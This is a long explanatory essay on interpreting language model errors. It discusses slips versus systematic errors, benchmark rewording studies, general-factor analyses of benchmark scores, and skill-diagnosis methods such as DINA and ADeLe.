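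More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with mathematics and rules. When Gemini 4 Carbon was switched from its high setting to its low one, the share of families it solved consistently fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematics and rules, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for pictures. A model that misreads a picture will probably keep reasoning from the wrong description, however long it works. The clearest slips came from small models following simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

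### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment on rewording, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models on 50 sets, each containing one version of every problem. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for one small model and around 15 for another. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy solution steps from their training text instead of reasoning.

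The spread between sets is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this criticism and points out that people also make arithmetic slips when the numbers change. It found no significant difference between the original and new versions for 21 of the 25 models, while three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

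The other 21 may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a modest decline. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a more suitable method, which allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change in 8 of 20 open models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

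The remaining failures probably had different causes. One model stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the sums, which suggests a weakness in arithmetic. Another improved when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the known quantities, so it had probably been losing track of them. Only two of the eight seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training text. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

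Mirzadeh and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered scores by up to 65%, and the ICLR post found a significant drop for every model. Showing the models worked solutions to eight other versions of the same problem, without the detail, generally didn't help much. The error was systematic, since it recurred across many problems and mostly persisted despite the worked solutions.

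*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant details, so the post used new details written by Claude Opus 4.6. The large drop appeared again, but many of the details could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a note that three of a basketball player's shots were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those details, the models' scores fell by at most about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

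GPT-4o was one of the original models, so its recovery suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the drop in 2024. The post shouldn't have counted the small kiwis as ambiguous, though, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The filter is also uncertain, since a second model kept 36% of the details instead of 12%, although the drop was insignificant with that selection too. Using models to decide which details are ambiguous may also remove the very details that mislead models. The rerun is still good evidence that these models don't subtract every stray number in a question.

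### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the inconsistent share of error changes as tasks get longer and models get larger. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. If a model has a chance p of getting an item right, and answers count only as right or wrong, this becomes:

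1 − p = (1 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The inconsistent share is the variance summed across all items, divided by the total error. It is 97% for model A and zero for model B. Hägele and colleagues used this formula for programming tasks and a related one for multiple-choice questions.

Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The inconsistent share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. One explanation is that models write more on harder questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this experiment is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. The researchers partly controlled for difficulty by comparing tries at the same question. The longer half of the tries was more inconsistent than the shorter half, although about equally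 accurate. So difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but a model may also keep writing because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors that were inconsistent fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on easy questions fit this pattern, since it makes few errors on them and most of those errors recur.

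Some of the rise in inconsistency on hard questions may result from how the measure is calculated. With right-or-wrong marking, the inconsistent share of a model's error on a single item equals p, its chance of answering correctly. If a model improves from 10% to 50% on a hard item, its inconsistent share therefore also rises from 10% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't show how much error there is, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied that a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance would put us in a much better position. That may be true, but anyone deciding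 whether to rely on a model needs to know how large the bias and variance are, as well as the share.

### What each kind of error implies

Slips matter most in long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a small error rate on each move makes a perfect solution unlikely. But repetition is an easy way to reduce them. If model A answers three times and we take the majority answer, its error rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging more answers from a real model also reduced variance, but left bias unchanged.

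Voting doesn't correct model B's error, because the model gives the same wrong answer all three times. A user might even take the agreement as confirmation. But a systematic error is easier to find and plan around than an intermittent one, because people can reproduce it.

A slip, meaning an error on an item the model usually gets right, is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Statistical models used to diagnose separate skills from test answers include a slip parameter for this reason. A systematic error points to a missing skill or a stable obstacle, and telling which requires removing the suspected obstacle. A single run is not enough to distinguish a slip from a systematic error. This also applies to memory tests, where models' results can be unstable.

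### A fair comparison with people

People also make slips. When Kelly and colleagues tried out their questions on people, a reviewer blamed the person rather than the question for 244 of the 248 wrong answers. Three out of four people who were asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one.

Nobody knows how consistent people are on the final benchmark, because their 90.8% comes from one try at one version of each family. If all their errors were slips, spread evenly, a person would get all sixteen answers right in about 21% of families. If all their errors were systematic and affected every version, the figure would be about 91%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% could therefore be slightly higher than the human figure or more than four times as high.

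To find out whether errors repeat, researchers would have to give the same people the same items again. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people only on everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so the errors weren't all slips. But this kind of retest can't show how many of the right answers were lucky. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) avoided this problem by giving people and models every item three times, in random order.

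Repetition also affects people and models differently. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) left out repetition because people get tired or lose interest, and may take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A model that starts each try afresh has none of these problems. New versions of an item, mixed in with other questions and spread over several days, would be fairer to people than exact repeats, as long as the models get the same versions.

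## Do scores on different tests rise and fall together?

Repeating and rewording an item can show that a model's error is systematic, but not whether to expect errors in other subjects. If a model miscounts a row of mugs, we should lower our expectations of it in chemistry and programming only if models that do badly on one test tend to do badly on the others.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, g, or general intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between different human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. It also cites studies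 that found a general factor in dogs and orangutans.

Analysts often use the first principal component to measure how much of the variation in test scores a single number can explain. They first rescale each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Each test then has a variance of 1, so k tests have a total variance of k. The first component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most across test takers, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Its variance divided by k is the share of the total variation that it explains.

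If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, all the weights are equal and the share is:

share explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With five tests and a correlation of 0.82, the first component explains about 86%. The share also depends on the number of tests:

| Correlation between tests | 5 tests | 12 tests | 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 41% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 54% | 52% |
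| 0.73 | 78% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.82 | 86% | 84% | 83% |

Even if five tests were completely unrelated, a single factor would account for 20% of the variation in their scores, so a high percentage from a handful of tests is less impressive than it sounds.

The component explains 86% of the variance of each test and misses the other 14%. A model's score on one test will therefore typically differ from the prediction by the square root of 0.14, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The average standard deviation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 20 points, which makes the typical error nearly 8 points. This understates the error, because the component is calculated partly from the test it is predicting. Predicting one test from the other four gives a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, or about 9 points.

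### The general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold in 591 models from the online repository Hugging Face. Most were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation was positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. (This is lower than the 75% in the table because factor analysis, unlike component analysis, sets aside variation that belongs to a single test or a small group of tests.)

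Part of the gap between the correlations for models and for people comes from the tests. Most of the models' tests were very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The models' tests were also narrower than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. But verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so narrowness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

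Two later studies found an even more dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, but only 19 models had scores on all five.

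Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index, which relies on scores on different tests rising and falling together. The index uses the scores of models that took both an old benchmark and a new one to estimate how hard each is relative to the other, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

### A second dimension

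Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single scale leaves out. Its first component explained about half the variance in scores, and a second was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks that involve operating software, but relatively weak on pictures and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

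Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found that two numbers per model describe most of the variation. They collected published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them from the rest. Half the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. For models newer than the data used to make the predictions, five known scores were enough to predict the others with a median error of 4.8 points.

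This is direct evidence that a model's results on some tests help predict its results on others. The predictions are good enough to place a new model roughly, but they may be too rough to rank leading models, which often differ by less than 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, which a predicted total score can't.

There may be more than two dimensions. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a common factor in six kinds of creative task across 83 models that remained after controlling for reasoning ability. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to changes in the models that researchers test. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) treats the number of significant factors as a minimum,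 because an ability that none of the benchmarks requires can't show up in the scores.

### When the general factor looks weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following six months. It explained 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers beginning to specialise instead of following the same recipe.

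The last figure is too uncertain to support this. To test for chance, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of about 64% or more. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models, so the data are consistent with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. The first component's fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is better evidence. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, and scores that bunch near the top of a test correlate less even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

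Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction creates negative correlations, because a model that is above its own general level on some tests must be below it on others. With five equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, although individual correlations may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science, for example, remained positively correlated at 0.59.

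*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a dominant general factor. It tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks covering 22 kinds of ability, including law, medicine, reasoning and software tool use. Its index of unevenness, which is 1 minus the average correlation between abilities, was 0.74. The average correlation was therefore only 0.26, which corresponds to a first component that explains about 29% of the variance.

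Some of the difference from Ilić and Gignac's 0.73 probably comes from the models. Correlations shrink when test takers are similar in ability, just as they do when items are similar in difficulty. Suppose f is the fraction of the original spread in general ability that remains, while the variation specific to each test stays the same. Then:

new correlation = r × f² ÷ (r × f² + 1 − r)

If the correlation between tests starts at 0.73, halving the spread among the models lowers it to 0.40, and cutting the spread to a third lowers it to 0.23. The standard deviation of scores averaged 20 points in Ilić and Gignac's sample, but was only about 8 to 13 points among the commercial models and among the open ones that Fang and colleagues tested. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, whereas a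 benchmark run only on recent models may rank them differently from other benchmarks.

The choice of tests must also affect how closely scores rise and fall together. When Fang and colleagues changed how much each subject counted towards the total score, models moved an average of 11 places in the ranking, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks. The same models were tested on all the benchmarks, so a narrow range of models can't explain that difference. Some of the unevenness in scores was superficial, though. Models specialised for agent work beat ordinary commercial models on tool use by 74.8 to 62.4, mainly because they had been trained on the exact output format that the tests required.

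A move of 11 places in a list of 304 is also quite small. By a rough calculation, such large changes in the weights would move a typical model dozens of places if the abilities correlated at only 0.26. The rankings therefore suggest that the abilities are more closely related than the index implies.

### How much should one error change our expectations?

If two tests correlate at 0.73, a model that scores one standard deviation below average on the first should score about 0.73 standard deviations below average on the second. A single item is much less informative than a whole test. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median length of 300 items and a median reliability of 0.97, meaning that two equivalent versions of a test would correlate at about 0.97. In a test with that length and reliability, two items correlate at only about 0.1 on average. If the test correlates at 0.73 with a different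 test, one of its items correlates at about 0.23 with the total score on the other.

If half the models fail an item, learning that a model failed it lowers that model's expected score on another test by about 0.23 standard deviations, or 5 points. One error should shift our estimate of a model's other scores, but only slightly, and even less if the models being compared have similar abilities.

Even this small shift may not apply to the strange failures that people argue about. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests used pictures, so their factor can't show whether miscounting the objects in a picture predicts anything about a written task. They also dropped items from some tests when success on the item did not go with a higher total score, which removes questions that strong models fail as often as weak ones.

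### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two requirements. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If the second requirement isn't met, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

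Language model benchmarks meet the first requirement more easily than the second. Epoch AI's summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its method note gives these two figures the other way round.)

HellaSwag fails both requirements in Ilić and Gignac's results. In this test, a model must choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and they classed it as a reasoning test. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, both mathematical, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test. They had expected the 12 tests to fall into four groups modelled on human abilities, but apart from the general factor they found only one group, which combined knowledge and reading. A low score on a benchmark labelled "reasoning"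 may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

### Why scores might rise together

A first component summarises correlations without explaining them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the single-cause explanation as a formula:

y = λ × g + ε

Here y is a model's score on an item, g is its general ability, λ is how strongly the item depends on that ability, and ε is everything else that affects the score. The opposite extreme is a model in which each benchmark measures its own ability and these abilities are unrelated. The positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different tests, rules out that extreme. It doesn't show that the correlations have a single cause, because other arrangements produce the same pattern.

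In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can rise and fall together without any general ability, as long as the tests draw on overlapping sets of skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. In a language model, these might be small skills such as keeping track of names or following a required format.

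Skills may also support each other as they develop. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, so reading and mathematics can become correlated even if they began unrelated. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation of human g in 2006.

Language models' scores on different tests could also rise together because of what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability governs performance on many tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which companies work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The post treats Claude as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

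Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In a sample of 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's own statistical model, which allows size to influence abilities, produced two large factors with 41% and 36%.

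The split is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Unlike the ordinary analysis, Kearns's model included size and stretched the ends of the scoring scale. When Kearns stretched the scale without including size, the two largest factors came out almost the same, at 41% and 37%. So the general factor seems to have split because of the change of scale rather than the inclusion of size. The correlation of 0.48 that remained after removing the effect of size is also about as high as the average correlation between tests taken by humans.

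Release date has a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Size and release date each explain part of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. Some of the rest may come from other differences between models, such as the amount and quality of their training text, which Ilić and Gignac couldn't measure for enough models.

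### From a group of models to a single model

A general factor doesn't imply that each model has a general ability inside it. Expensive laptops tend to have faster processors, sharper screens and larger disks than cheap ones. If you tested a few hundred laptops, the scores would correlate and a first component would explain much of the variation. But no part inside a laptop corresponds to that component, and cracking the screen doesn't slow the processor. The correlations come from how manufacturers choose which parts to combine.

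If developers improve both counting and chemistry with every release, scores on the two will correlate across language models even if separate parts of each network handle them. We would then expect worse chemistry from an unidentified model that made a counting error, because it is more likely to be old or small. If we already knew which model it was and how well it did in chemistry, we would learn very little more about its chemistry from the counting error.

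A mechanism that every ability depends on can also fail to appear as a factor. People need oxygen to do any mental test, but oxygen doesn't show up in the correlations because everyone taking the test has enough of it. Similarly, factor analysis can't detect a mechanism that works equally well in every model in the sample.

To learn how abilities are connected inside one model, researchers have to change the model, for example by disabling part of it, and see which abilities are affected. For this reason, Kearns makes no causal claims from benchmark scores and recommends such experiments.

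Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden ability. They define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, which evaluators can estimate without knowing what causes it. This is a sensible way to measure a model's average level. But they also want to measure how success declines as tasks get harder, since two models with the same average may fail on different tasks. This requires a single ranking of tasks by difficulty, but the ranking can differ between people and models, and between languages for the same models.

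### Achievement or intelligence?

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise acquired through training. Gignac and Szodorai defined intelligence in 2024 as the capacity to complete new tasks, so high scores on familiar tasks may not show it. A student who has practised on hundreds of past papers can get a top mark without being good at unfamiliar problems. Likewise, a language model's training text may contain a lot of material that resembles the tests.

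Ilić and Gignac wrote that it remained to be determined whether the general factor is achievement, though Krakauer describes them as having concluded that it is. Their data couldn't settle the question, because none of the 12 tests was a good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A strong general factor could appear in either case, since models that had simply learned more from their training would do better in many subjects at once, and so would models that were better at solving new problems.

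After the IBM program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a better way to decide, in which experts on human intelligence would write a completely new set of tests and the program would take them without further preparation. Open research problems are now a test of this kind, since nobody can have published the answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's contribution to the spanning-tree algorithm is therefore hard to explain as achievement alone, although it can't show what caused the correlations between test scores in Ilić and Gignac's much smaller models.

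## Can an error be traced to one ability among several?

Scores on different tests rise and fall together, which helps us predict a model's results but doesn't explain a particular mistake. In one word problem, a model must work out how many kiwis Oliver has. It has to follow the story, ignore a remark that some of the kiwis are small, and add 44, 58 and 88. A wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these steps. Most test items need several abilities, so to find out which one was lacking, we have to compare the model's answer with its answers to items that need a different combination.

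### Working out which skill is missing

Teachers have the same problem with pupils, and researchers in education have developed statistical methods for dealing with it. They start with a table, known as a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each item needs. This one is invented:

| Invented item | Subtracting digits | Borrowing | Understanding a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | yes | no | no |
| 52 − 37 | yes | yes | no |
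| Ana has 52 stamps and gives away 37. How many are left? | yes | yes | yes |

A pupil who solves the first item but fails the other two probably can't borrow. A pupil who fails only the last one probably has trouble with the story. We can't be certain, because pupils sometimes get an item wrong even though they have the skills it requires, and sometimes guess correctly without those skills.

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") allows for both. It gives the chance that test taker i answers item j correctly:

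P(X_ij = 1) = 1 − s_j, if test taker i has every skill that item j needs

P(X_ij = 1) = g_j, if any of those skills is missing

Here s_j is the probability of a slip and g_j is the probability of a lucky guess. The "and" in the name means that the item requires all of its skills, so lacking one lowers the chance of a correct answer as much as lacking all of them.

Suppose an item needs a single skill, the slip probability is 0.1 and the guess probability is 0.2. Before the test, there is a 50% chance that the model has the skill. It would fail 10% of the time with the skill and 80% of the time without it, so after one failure the chance that it has the skill is:

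(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%

A second failure on a similar item lowers the chance to about 1.5%, but only if the errors are independent. They aren't independent if, for instance, the same confusing phrase caused both.

Now suppose the item needs two skills, A and B, and the model has a 50% chance of having each. A failure lowers the chance for each skill only to 36%, because the lack of either could have caused it. If the model then correctly answers an item that needs only A, the chance that it has A rises to 72%. The chance that it has B falls to 22%, even though the second item did not need B. A success can therefore help identify the cause of an earlier failure.

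The fraction problems that Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave to language models come from a standard example of this method. The problems need up to five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, so a pupil could have any of 32 combinations of skills. Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared six statistical models on the pupils' answers, and the one that fit best was a model in which each skill separately raises the chance of success. Having some of the skills was apparently better than having none, which the DINA model rules out.

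The diagnosis also depends on the table listing every skill a question requires. A table written for pupils would list only counting for the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", because pupils can see the letters. A language model that failed because it received tokens instead of individual letters would look as if it could not count.

### When the wrong answer identifies the fault

These methods use only whether an answer is right or wrong. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978) that the specific wrong answer can be more informative, because many pupils who get subtractions wrong consistently follow a faulty procedure.

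The correct answer to 305 − 127 is 178. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one, whichever is on top, will answer 222. A pupil who turns the 0 into a 9 when borrowing, but forgets to take 1 from the 3, will answer 278. Each fault also produces particular wrong answers to other subtractions, so a teacher can check the diagnosis with a few more problems.

Some errors by language models point just as clearly to a specific fault. A model that gives Oliver 185 kiwis instead of 190 has almost certainly subtracted the five small ones rather than added wrongly. But diagnosing errors this way requires a list of possible faults, and a list drawn up for children will not include a preference for numbers that are common in text. It also works badly for multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options may not include the answer that the fault would produce.

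### Rating how much of each ability an item needs

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates how much of each ability a test item demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. These ratings can distinguish a one-line deduction from a long proof, while a table of skills would show only that both need logic. Eleven of the 18 scales are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other features that make an item harder.

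They applied the scales to 16,108 items covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, and called the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The language model GPT-4o rated the items, using a rubric for each scale that described every level and gave three sample items per level. The 2025 preprint gives the example of a well-known test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The test taker has to work out that Sally will look in the basket. This item might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

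Fifteen models then answered the items, from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its first full reasoning model, o1. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured.
2. Calculate the share of these items that the model gets right at each level.
3. Fit a curve that falls as the level rises, using the two-parameter formula from item response theory with the rated level as the difficulty.
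4. Read off the ability, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. (Strictly, they use the area under the curve, which is usually about the same.)

For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items remained after the first step. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, which means it would get about half the items at level 4.3 right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. Its average score on the remaining items was 62%. According to the preprint, adding many copies of the hardest items would lower this average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change.

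Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands suggests why the model fails. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It got 90.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, where a typical item demands no more than level 2 in any of the three kinds, and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems, where the demands reach 4 or 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 61.8% on an easier set of olympiad problems. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier olympiad set but more scientific knowledge, so missing knowledge is the likelier cause of many of the model's GPQA errors.

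Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call such explanations causal, which is too strong because they compared different items and did not change one demand while holding the others fixed. Their first step also keeps items on which two demands are equally high. If an item demands level 4 of both science and logic, a failure lowers the model's measured ability in both. They acknowledge in the supplement that the method depends on which demands tend to occur together in the collection.

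### Items that are hard or easy for other reasons

Atypicality is one of three features that can make a score misleading even if the ratings of ability are correct. It is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. A model may have memorised the answer to a typical item, which makes it look more able than it is.

Volume is based on how long a competent person would need to complete an item. Ten easy additions marked as a single item need no more mathematical ability than one addition, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. This makes the model look less able than it is, as with the longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

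Unguessability is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would get an item right, and it did fairly well even from these three ratings alone.

They also checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks tests the ability it is meant to test. The items had to cover a good range of levels of that ability and, on average, require little of any other. No benchmark met both requirements. The items in MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, differed mainly in how much searching through text they required. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a realistic medical task will always need several abilities. Still, a low score on a benchmark like this doesn't reliably show which ability a model lacks.

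### How well do the ratings predict errors?

If the ratings capture what makes a model fail, they should predict its results on new items. The usual measure is the AUROC. Take one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

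| Information given to the predictor | New items from familiar benchmarks | Items from unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales plus unguessability | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Everything except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| A single rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 |

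A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched the full set of ratings on familiar benchmarks. It did slightly worse on new tasks (0.79 against 0.81), and the gap was much larger on unfamiliar benchmarks. Predictions from the ratings were also well calibrated. On familiar benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average.

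This is good evidence that the ratings carry information about which questions are hard for models, but weaker evidence that they can identify the ability responsible for an error. On unfamiliar benchmarks, asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 gives about four fifths of the improvement over chance that all 19 ratings give. Six ratings do almost as well as the full set. If most of the predictive power comes from general difficulty, correctly predicting that a model will fail doesn't establish which of its abilities was too weak.

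The predictor in the table also learns directly from each model's successes and failures, rather than from the ability profiles. The supplement tests the profiles with a formula that turns each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success and averages the chances. The best version of the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar benchmarks. That is quite good for a formula with so little fitting, but not much better than the 0.73 that the trained predictor reached with a single difficulty rating.

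In *Scales++*, a separate group (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose a small, varied sample of items from a collection of six benchmarks. With only 0.25% of the items, they predicted a model's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This saves a lot of money on testing, but predicting a total score doesn't require correctly explaining any single failure.

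### Can a language model be trusted to rate the items?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, since it may seem circular to use a language model to judge what is demanding for language models. The five people rated a sample of items and then settled their differences over several rounds. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, the people's original ratings averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86.

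GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. They were still the easiest when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so GPT-4o's role as rater probably doesn't explain this. Overall, DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted the models' results about as well as GPT-4o's did, while a much smaller Llama model's ratings did somewhat worse. The choice of rater therefore seems to matter little as long as the rater is competent.

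A more serious problem is that people and a language model can agree about what an item demands while both overlook what makes it hard for a particular system. According to the supplement, two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently. The scales would therefore do little to explain why a model misses the changed fact in the surgeon riddle. ADeLe also covers only text, so it can't diagnose the picture errors that account for most of the failures on Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of easy items.

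The meaning of the levels is not entirely clear either. According to the supplement, a group of 10 people should very probably include someone who can solve a level 1 item, a group of 100 someone who can solve a level 2 item, and so on. By that rule, only about three people in 10,000 could solve a level 4 item. But the preprint suggested that saying where Sally will look for her marble might be level 4, and most children over five can do that. At least on that scale, the levels can't be human success rates.

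*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to put the scales on a firmer footing by defining an item's level from the share of the world's population that would solve it:

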